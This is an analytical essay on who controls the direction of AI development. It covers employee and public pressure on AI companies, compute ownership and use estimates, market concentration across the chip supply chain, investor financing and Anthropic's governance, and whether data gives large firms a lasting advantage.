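Skilled researchers, unlike neighbours or voters, can leave and take their knowledge to a rival. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Defense Department found other suppliers, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025. The protest changed which company did the work and, for several years, what Google would offer. Managers can drop a promise in their company's published principles whenever they want, whereas Politico's managers could not simply withdraw from their contract with the union.

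Employees do not always want more restraint. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days. This is the clearest case of staff power, and the employees used it to support the chief executive against directors whose duty was to the public.

A single dissenter has much less protection. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of its safety teams, and accused him of leaking information. That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive. He also said the company had earlier formally warned him for sending the board a memo about OpenAI's weak security against foreign spies. OpenAI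 replied that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without OpenAI's internal records. Either way, it is hard to find a decision about OpenAI's models that the dispute changed. California's 2025 law now protects employees who report catastrophic risks to public officials or to their own managers, but it does not cover reports to outside researchers.

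Bad publicity can change a product faster than a strike can when the product depends on users' trust. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that would regularly take screenshots so that an AI system could search them later. Security researchers showed how easily a thief could read the stored data. Within weeks Microsoft said it would leave the feature off by default, and then postponed the release. Recall reached most compatible computers in April 2025 with stronger protection. The criticism delayed Recall and changed its design, but Microsoft did not abandon it.

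### Non-profits and universities

Some people try to build an alternative instead of influencing the companies. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 because its founders wanted to develop AI without having to make a profit. Four years later it created a commercial arm to raise money for compute. After an attempt to dismiss Altman failed, the company planned to free that arm from the non-profit's control. Dozens of charities and a group of former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, to intervene.

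OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025. Under the structure the two officials accepted in October, the non-profit appoints the company's directors and initially owned about 26 percent of the business. A safety committee can stop the release of a model. The campaigners had found officials with the legal power to block the plan, and they won binding commitments. How much those commitments restrain the company will depend on whether the committee ever uses its power to stop a profitable model.

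Universities can pursue projects that have little commercial appeal. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which has tens of thousands of speakers. They also published the training method and respected website owners' requests not to use their sites' text. Apertus changed the direction of research in a small way by showing that a public institution could build such a model under those conditions, but it was less capable than the leading commercial models.

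Cost limits how far others can follow. The Swiss researchers had a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. In August 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that releases its data and code along with its models, announced $152 million in funding to build open models for scientists. The US National Science Foundation provided about half of the money and Nvidia the rest.

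## How concentrated computing power is, and who controls it

At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, several hundred times as many as the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus. A few firms clearly hold far more computing power than anyone else. It is harder to establish whether they also control the companies that rent it from them, and that depends more on contracts than on the number of chips.

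### Who owns the chips

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, the latest with final figures, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly a quarter, mostly in TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

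No public register lists who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for around half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate how much each one buys. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data centres brought in about 88 percent of that total, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was a little over 21 percent. Epoch AI then checks such figures against each company's capital spending. It raised analysts' estimate of Meta's share from about 11 percent to about 13 percent, because the lower figure implied that Nvidia's chips made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, when the company was investing heavily in AI.

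Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of simple calculations each can perform per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Performance in real work also depends on memory, software and the links between chips, so Google's lead in useful computing power is less certain than its lead in H100-equivalents.

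The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That would add about a tenth to the Chinese total of roughly a million, which hardly changes the comparison with Google.

By the usual index, ownership is less concentrated than a 71 percent share suggests. Google had about 25 percent and Meta about 11.5 percent, which leaves 34.5 percent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. If those three held equal shares, the five companies would contribute

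$$25^2 + 4 \times 11.5^2 \approx 1{,}150$$

to the HHI. If Microsoft were as large as Google and Oracle owned almost nothing, they would contribute about 1,470. Smaller owners would add a little, but the total would probably stay below the US agencies' threshold of 1,800. A company that wants to rent has fewer choices than this implies, however, because Meta does not run a cloud business and the other four keep some of their chips for themselves.

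Newer capital spending figures suggest that the hyperscalers are still building quickly. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87 percent more than a year earlier. A full year at that rate would total $726 billion. Nvidia received 26.8 cents of each dollar, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Google's and Amazon's own chips may explain part of that fall, but more expensive memory and buildings could also have reduced Nvidia's share.

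### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Ownership figures count a rented chip as the cloud company's, so they don't show which developer is training models on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use separately, based on company disclosures about electricity and spending and on analysis of large data centres.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
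|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power. The ranges for Google and Meta are wider because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of its business.

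The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) had already concluded that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. That conclusion depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running, and their share was 51 percent.

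Other AI developers, companies that host open-weight models, and businesses with specialised models use some of the remaining computing power. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and businesses that pay for Gemini. Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems, including the recommender systems that choose which videos and advertisements people see.

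Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its compute for its most advanced AI and half for its recommender systems. At the end of that year, Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. If the split still held, about 5 percent of the world total was used to choose posts and advertisements for Meta's users, about as much as all Chinese companies owned, though Meta had probably moved some of it to its AI laboratory by then. Google's figure is unknown, so nobody can give a reliable world total for advertising and recommendations, but both companies credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses. Meta both owns and controls the chips it uses to rank advertisements, since its managers need no supplier's or tenant's consent to use them this way.

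The developers' share could grow quickly. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's stock roughly tripled. Epoch AI illustrates what would follow if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent and both trends continued. After $t$ years, their share would be

$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

which passes 40 percent in two and a half years and 80 percent in five. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the change sooner. According to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a Chinese summary of the forecast, Patel thinks the two companies will control most usable AI compute by 2028. They would take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt as the one before.

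If Patel is right, the hyperscalers will have two enormous customers instead of many small ones. Buyers that large can usually bargain hard, but Galbraith saw that they have less leverage in a shortage, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

### Concentration at each layer

The hyperscalers depend on suppliers, most of which have fewer rivals than the hyperscalers do. Akimitsu calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for several layers of the supply chain.

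| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19 percent (largest company) | About 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63 percent (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74 percent (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57 percent (largest company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90 percent (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100 percent (ASML) | About 10,000 |

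These scores are lower bounds, because the calculation leaves out the squared shares of small firms that a data source groups together. The packaging score, for example, is only the square of TSMC's 90 percent share. Akimitsu gives no index for AI processors, but one company's 86 percent share would by itself add almost 7,400 points.

The score for models is also the least reliable, because it comes from a single day of data from OpenRouter, which has many software developers among its users. Akimitsu groups leading models by their developers' nationality and gets a very different result, an HHI of about 5,500 in 2026, because nearly all of the developers are American or Chinese. A customer could therefore choose among a dozen companies that are all under the authority of just two governments.

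The OECD gives higher shares for 2023, when the three largest cloud companies had 74 percent of their market and Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports 67 percent for the same three cloud companies in the second quarter of 2026. The changes in the cloud figure, from 74 to 63 to 67 percent, are more likely to come from differences in what the analysts counted as cloud services than from concentration falling and then rising again. Akimitsu and Haranas both use data from Synergy Research Group, and in the year to mid-2026 Amazon lost two percentage points while Google gained two. Microsoft would have had to gain about four points to lift the total from 63 to 67.

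Cloud market shares also differ from shares of AI compute because they measure revenue, including revenue from ordinary websites and databases, and leave out Meta's chips.

Nvidia's 90 percent figure similarly excludes Google's TPUs, which are not graphics processors. TPUs made up almost 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia's share of AI computing power therefore couldn't have been much above 80 percent, even before subtracting the chips that Amazon, AMD and Huawei make. Nvidia was still dominant, but its largest customers had begun to supply their own chips.

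### Investments that return as revenue

The companies in these layers also invest in one another, including through what investors call circular financing. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which agrees to spend $10 billion on that company's cloud. If providing the compute costs $6 billion, the cloud company has obtained $10 billion worth of shares for $6 billion. It also reports $10 billion in revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything.

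The arrangement can make sense, because the developer gets compute it could not otherwise afford and may later find customers whose money will pay for that compute. If the developer never finds them, the cloud company loses the value of its shares in the developer and one of its biggest customers at the same time.

By the end of 2025, the largest AI companies had announced or disclosed several such arrangements:

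| Investor and developer | Investment | What the developer agreed to buy or use |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | A stake of about 27 percent after October 2025 | A further $250 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion | Amazon's cloud and its Trainium chips |
| Google in Anthropic | More than $3 billion | Up to 1 million TPUs |
| Microsoft and Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $15 billion | $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, using Nvidia chips |
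| Nvidia in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, under a letter of intent | Data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |

Few of these deals were fully circular. Microsoft and Nvidia offered Anthropic at most half of what it promised to spend on Microsoft's cloud, so the rest had to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue from customers has since grown, from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Circular financing helps explain how developers obtained so much compute early on, but it explains less of their spending once customers and other investors are paying.

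A supplier can also finance a customer without buying its shares. In October 2025, the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to about a tenth of AMD at one cent per share, if OpenAI bought enough of its chips and AMD's share price rose far enough. A supplier that offers its own shares to win an order has little power over that customer. AMD was trying to catch up with Nvidia, which did not need to make such an offer.

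The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that cloud owners are in the best position whatever happens, because they can absorb losses while AI developers need ever more compute. This argument addresses who will profit, but not who decides what the developers build.

### What the contracts allow

Federal Trade Commission staff obtained documents on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They reported in January 2025 that the developers had to spend a large part of their partners' investment on those partners' cloud services. Some cloud companies also had the right to be consulted on important decisions, and had access to sensitive technical and business information. These terms are good evidence of influence, since a partner that learns of a plan early can object to it or copy it, but the staff did not show that a cloud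 company had made a developer abandon a project.

OpenAI has loosened its ties to Microsoft and now also rents computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Its models are also available through Amazon's cloud, which competes with Microsoft's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that OpenAI gave up some revenue in the process. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue when customers use its models through Microsoft.

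The clearest restriction on research in the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI applied to Microsoft, which owned the data centres OpenAI used. Until October 2025, their agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) on its own. Microsoft had accepted this limit to keep access to OpenAI's models.

Anthropic has relied on several chip suppliers from the start. It uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors, so it can move some work if one supplier raises its prices. But it cannot move everything quickly, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana supplied more than 40 percent of the compute it was using at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

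In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Colossus 1 provides about 300,000 H100-equivalents and was built to train Musk's own models.

The deal can support either side of the argument. SpaceX chose to rent its machines to a rival rather than withhold them, as one would expect if owners mainly want income. But Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price, and it now relies partly on a competitor with a reason to want it to fail. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, both SpaceX and Anthropic had entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure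 companies. Anthropic probably qualified because it sells access to its models online, though it runs them largely on other companies' machines.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Owning shares in a developer does not necessarily give an investor influence over it. Court records made public in 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat.

Investors who buy Anthropic shares on the stock market will have almost as little say. According to Fortune, under the structure Anthropic set out when it filed to go public in October 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through their own company. They keep that vote even if they give away most of their other shares.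 It lapses only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

Amazon and Google can't outvote the founders however much they invest, which weakens the idea that whoever pays for the compute directs the research. The broader worry about a few people deciding the direction of AI remains, because seven founders and a handful of trustees are fewer people than the shareholders of any hyperscaler.

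Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Whatever votes they hold, the founders can choose only projects that help the company meet those payments, which favours products with large and early revenue. This pressure comes from the cost of compute, so it would remain even if Anthropic rented from fifty suppliers.

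### Would a crash favour the largest companies?

The spending may not last. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates that American business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5 percent of national output in the third quarter of 2026, about twice its average from 2009 to 2024. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to be using most of the world's compute within a few years. For their supply to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, the growth in compute will slow down.

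Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Railway history offers some support for this warning. After the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of America's track became insolvent. Bankers, most famously J. P. Morgan, reorganised and combined many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the network.

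Long contracts could produce a similar result in AI. Suppose a developer has promised to pay $50 billion a year for compute and its revenue falls to $30 billion. Its cloud supplier could cancel the contract, but in a crash few other customers would want the machines, so it might accept shares in place of the missing $20 billion. A supplier with little formal control would then become an important owner when the developer was least able to refuse its terms.

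In the telecoms bust around 2001, companies that had laid too much fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and the cheap cable they left behind helped a new generation of internet businesses. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, on Princeton University's CITP Blog, gives two reasons to doubt that an AI bust would help newcomers in the same way. Earlier infrastructure owners could not collect enough of the gains to justify their investment, whereas hyperscalers may be able to charge AI developers heavily. Chips also lose value much faster than cable, so a newcomer who bought five-year-old processors at a bankruptcy sale would be competing against machines several times as efficient.

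Open-weight models might outlast a crash, as fibre once did, because anyone who had downloaded one could go on using it after its developer failed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. That gap is small for most users, but it would grow if the crash also ruined the companies that release open-weight models.

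Wheeler's warning depends on the largest companies having money to spend when others have none. They earn income from advertising, shopping and office software that does not depend on AI, but they no longer have much to spare. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or use their savings to keep building. Oracle, which is smaller than the other four and has borrowed heavily, could get into financial trouble.

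After an AI crash, data centre buildings and power connections might also go to different buyers. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. In that case, the crash would leave fewer companies developing advanced models but more companies owning data centres.

### How to tell whether owners use their control

A cloud company can cut off a customer. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud in the mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could not prevent the unit from going elsewhere, and the unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon. A developer that needed hundreds of thousands of chips during a shortage would find it much harder to switch providers.

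A shortage of computing power is the best time to check whether cloud owners are using their control of it against AI developers. If they were, they would favour their own laboratories and make rivals wait, even when the rivals offered to pay as much. Google has an obvious opportunity to do this, since it supplies Anthropic with TPUs while competing against Anthropic's models. Yet in April 2026 it agreed to supply Anthropic with several more gigawatts of computing capacity over the following years, at a time when Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind had fallen behind Anthropic in coding agents. Google profits from its Anthropic shares as well as from renting out the chips, so this does not prove that an owner without such a stake would do the same. Delivery dates, and the prices that different customers paid for the same chips, would be better evidence than the announcement.

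If a compute supplier directly controlled a developer's research, an internal message might show that the developer had dropped a project because the supplier objected, or a contract might limit the size or purpose of the models the developer could train. Structural power, where a developer avoids projects for fear of its supplier's reaction, would leave no such record. OpenAI offers a possible comparison, because it depended almost entirely on Microsoft for compute until 2025 and now has several suppliers. If fear of Microsoft had been holding it back, it should since have started projects that would hurt Microsoft's business. But such projects could have another explanation, because OpenAI also became much richer over the same period and could afford projects it might once have rejected on cost alone.

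## Whether data gives large firms a lasting advantage

Some critics think that data protects the largest companies from competition at least as well as chips do. Anthropic, for example, can rent chips from SpaceX, a competitor, but not Google's record of what billions of people search for. Others reply that most useful data is free or for sale, and that a developer with enough compute can manage without the rest. Both sides can be right, because they often mean different kinds of data.

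### Who holds which data

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Can a rival obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Millions of websites, and anyone who has copied them | Mostly, though more sites now block AI crawlers |
| Licensed content | Publishers, record companies and discussion sites | Usually, if it can pay |
| User interactions | Companies with popular products | Seldom, except by attracting its own users |
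| Business records | Hospitals, banks, manufacturers and other firms | Only if the owner agrees |
| Synthetic data and purpose-made training tasks | Whoever produces them | Yes, with compute, skilled staff and a capable model |

Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that large firms gain their advantage from holding several kinds of data at once. Google can train models on YouTube, where people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, and it has told other companies that training on YouTube videos would break the site's terms of service. Microsoft owns the code repository GitHub and the professional network LinkedIn. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

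AI companies hold only a small share of business records. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes how firms that build specialised applications pay a model provider to fine-tune (train further) a model on the firms' own data. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) notes that what a customised model learns does not pass into the provider's general model. The provider still benefits, because the customised model improves as the customer's staff use it, which makes it harder for the customer to change provider.

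### The feedback loop

User interactions are the hardest kind of data to buy, and they can reinforce a company's lead. Drivers who use Google Maps show Google how fast traffic is moving. Google uses this data to predict delays. Better predictions attract more drivers, who supply more data. A rival with fewer drivers makes worse predictions, so it struggles to attract more of them.

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model this loop as a contest between an incumbent and a newcomer. The value of company $i$'s product to a customer is

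$$v_i = s_i + f_i(N_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the product's value without any customer data, $N_i$ is the number of customers the company has served, and $f_i$ is its learning curve, which shows how much value their data adds. The company with more data today does not always win. The result depends on how much each company can still learn, and how soon.

Suppose data makes the incumbent's product worth an extra $10 a month to each customer, and more data would add nothing. A newcomer has a better algorithm but no data. Each month of serving customers adds $4 to its product's monthly value, up to a limit of $12. The two products are otherwise equal and cost the same to provide. If the incumbent sells at cost, the newcomer must charge $10 below cost in the first month, $6 below in the second and $2 below in the third. From then on its product is worth $2 more than the incumbent's, so it can charge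 $2 above cost and recover the $18 it lost on each customer in nine months. If the newcomer's data could add no more than $10, it would never recover the money, so it would have no reason to enter.

With 10 million customers, those early losses come to $180 million. A newcomer with a better algorithm therefore still needs patient investors.

In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright apply the theory to smart thermostats and driver-assistance systems. A smart thermostat learns a household's preferences quickly, so Nest, which made the first one, now has strong competitors. But a driver-assistance system that is right 99.99 percent of the time is much more valuable than one that is right 90 percent of the time, and the last few errors involve rare events such as dust storms. Each extra million miles of driving can therefore stay valuable long after average accuracy has levelled off.

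A lasting lead also depends on whether one person's data improves the product for others. A thermostat that adapts to one family's habits is no better for the family next door. This discourages existing customers from leaving but does not help win new ones. A company has the strongest position when each user's data improves the product both for that user and for others, as might happen with a chatbot that remembered each user and also improved from everyone's corrections.

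A lead from data will be short if the data goes out of date quickly, if rivals can copy the improvements by looking at the product, or if they can buy a substitute for the data. Even a huge collection may lack the data a particular product needs. The founder of x.ai, which made an assistant that arranged meetings by email, was not worried by Google's millions of calendars and messages, because none of them showed an AI agent negotiating a time with a person.

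Forcing the leader to share its data can backfire in this model. A newcomer that expects to receive the data has less reason to collect its own by offering early discounts, so customers may pay more in the meantime. This is relevant to Google, which a US court has ordered to share some of its search data.

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed evidence of the data feedback loop in a chatbot. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long randomised tests, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. But users' reactions were noisy, and the main training signal came from paid annotators who compared the model's answers. A rival could also hire annotators, but it would find it harder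 to obtain millions of real conversations for them to judge, or to test each new version on the public.

Meta's loop also affected what kind of AI it built. The company measured engagement, so it selected models that were better at keeping people chatting. A company that recorded whether users had solved a problem could run the same loop and end up with a different product.

### What a doubling of data gains

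Language models learn mostly from text, and researchers have measured how quickly the returns to more text diminish. They record a model's "loss", which is its average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected a well-known formula that researchers at DeepMind had fitted in 2022. With $N$ as the number of the model's parameters and $D$ as the number of training tokens, the loss is

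$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi et al., 2026) explains the three terms. The constant reflects the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The middle term is the error added by having too small a model, and the last is the error added by having too little data.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives

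$$L \approx 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974$$

Doubling the text multiplies the data term by $2^{-0.3658}$, or about 0.78, reducing it from 0.075 to 0.058. The total loss falls to 1.957, an improvement of less than 1 percent. Halving the data term would take nearly seven times as much text. A rival with only a tenth of the text would have a loss about 5 percent higher.

These percentages understate the gain, because most of the loss cannot be removed. The doubling eliminates about 11 percent of the rest, which customers may notice. The formula is also only a fit to particular experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating such laws as universal.

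A company probably cannot escape diminishing returns by owning more ordinary text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent, which describes how quickly a model's loss falls as training data grows, from two properties of the text. These are how fast extra context makes the next word easier to predict and how fast the correlation between words fades with distance. If that is right, returns from more data diminish at much the same rate for every developer that trains on similar text.

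### Why rare data is different

The formula averages over all text, so it can hide the value of a small, unusual collection. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains the curve by treating a model's knowledge as many separate skills, a few common and most rare. Models learn the common skills first. More text helps because it contains examples of rarer skills, but repeating the same text adds no new examples.

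Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to recognise a certain crop disease, and one web page in 10 million describes a case. A billion pages would contain 100 cases, and two billion would contain only 200. A seed company with 1,000 field reports could supply all the examples needed while increasing the number of documents by only a millionth. The model's average loss would hardly change, but it would gain a skill that its rivals lacked.

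Lovelace and colleagues report that compute is growing faster than the supply of good data, and that the shortage is worst in mathematics, code and languages with little written text. They trained hundreds of small models on repeated data and found that each extra pass did more harm than the last, especially to large models. But developers can get more from scarce text if they choose the model's size well. With 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the older formula gave a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, while the new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted text better, with a perplexity (roughly the number of words it is choosing between) of 17.7 instead of 20.4.

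At larger compute budgets, the formula implies that extra compute is better used to train a bigger model than to repeat the data more times. Compute can therefore make up for some missing data, which partly shifts the barrier from data to compute.

### A less open web

New developers can copy less of the web than OpenAI could when it began. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles about 20 percent of the world's web traffic, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. A company that had already copied those customers' sites could keep its copies.

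Google has a further advantage because website owners want to appear in its search results. Radsch reports that they cannot keep their pages out of Google's AI-written summaries without risking their place in those results. They can block a start-up's crawler without that risk. Google's access to these pages comes from its dominance in search, so a rival could not match it just by building a better crawler.

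Developers can pay for some of the content they can no longer take. According to Radsch, Reddit made $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI. Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The largest technology companies can easily afford such licences, but a start-up that has raised $10 million could not afford even one of these.

Radsch finds that exclusive deals between content owners and AI developers are "extraordinarily rare", and accepts that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while that remains true. Some deals have a similar effect without being formally exclusive. For example, a publisher may receive cloud credits that tie it to one provider. After its agreement with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, so for a time only Google could show new Reddit posts.

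Legal risk also favours rich companies. Anthropic could afford its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, and Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers from copyright claims over their AI products. A small developer can seldom make that promise, even if its model is just as good.

Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, regard such expenses as an ordinary cost of doing business. Both work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. They count an entry cost as a barrier only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than a remedy would. That definition may suit a court deciding whether to intervene, but a cost that only a dozen companies can pay still limits who can choose the direction of AI.

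### Synthetic data as a substitute

A developer without users can produce some of its own training data. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The developers started with examples made by people and other models. They then had the agent attempt tasks whose results software could check, and used its attempts as the main source of data for the next round of training.

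Training data is much more useful when a better model produces or labels it. *CUA-Master* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of training raised a similar agent's scores by more than 25 points on two tests. Stronger annotating models consistently led to larger gains, while an agent that learned from its own data improved much less. This supports Radsch's argument that synthetic data mostly strengthens companies that already have good models and good data. A newcomer could pay to use a leading model, but the leading developers' terms generally forbid customers from training competing models on the output. Newcomers can avoid this restriction by using open-weight models, as long as good ones remain available.

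Radsch's argument does not cover synthetic mathematical data or physics simulations. Software can check answers in those areas without human examples, so a newcomer needs compute and well-designed problems more than it needs users.

### Data, compute or distribution?

A large user base has not been essential to leading in AI. OpenAI took the lead in 2022 with few users, ahead of Google and Meta, which had many. The eight developers that the OECD found at the frontier in April 2026 included specialised newcomers from the United States and China. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among US businesses in Ramp's data without owning a search engine or a social network.

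These newcomers showed that a company without many users can build a leading model, but they did not show that it can then attract users. Abbott and Marar report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which both used OpenAI's models, together had 73.9 percent of the chatbot market in December 2025. Google's Gemini had 14.6 percent, despite Google's enormous store of user data. Habit and distribution explain these shares better than data does.

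In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) directly compared data with distribution. They recruited 2,354 desktop internet users and offered some of the Google users among them $10 to switch to Microsoft's Bing for two weeks. Of those offered the money, 58 percent switched, and a third of them kept Bing when they were free to go back. Many had found it better than they expected.

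The researchers then used Bing's records to estimate how much Google's data would help Bing. More data improved results, but with diminishing returns. Access to Google's data would have raised Bing's click-through rate, a standard measure of how relevant results are, from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. In their model, sharing the data hardly changed market shares, while removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent. They call the data estimate more speculative than their other findings. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

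Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) likewise attributes the high cost of leading models to compute, talent and infrastructure. The evidence so far supports that view for general-purpose models. Data matters more in fields where rare cases are valuable, but hospitals or manufacturers often own that data, rather than large AI companies. Data could still become more important if, as Korinek argued in his INET article, private collections gain value as developers run out of public text. That would help companies with large amounts of user-generated content.

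A direct test would be to train the same model twice with equal compute, once with a company's private data and once without, and ask customers to compare the two versions on their own work. Only the company could run that test, though a regulator could ask to see the results. It would also help to know how much the newest tenth of the user data improves the model. If that data adds almost nothing, a rival could catch up with far fewer users.

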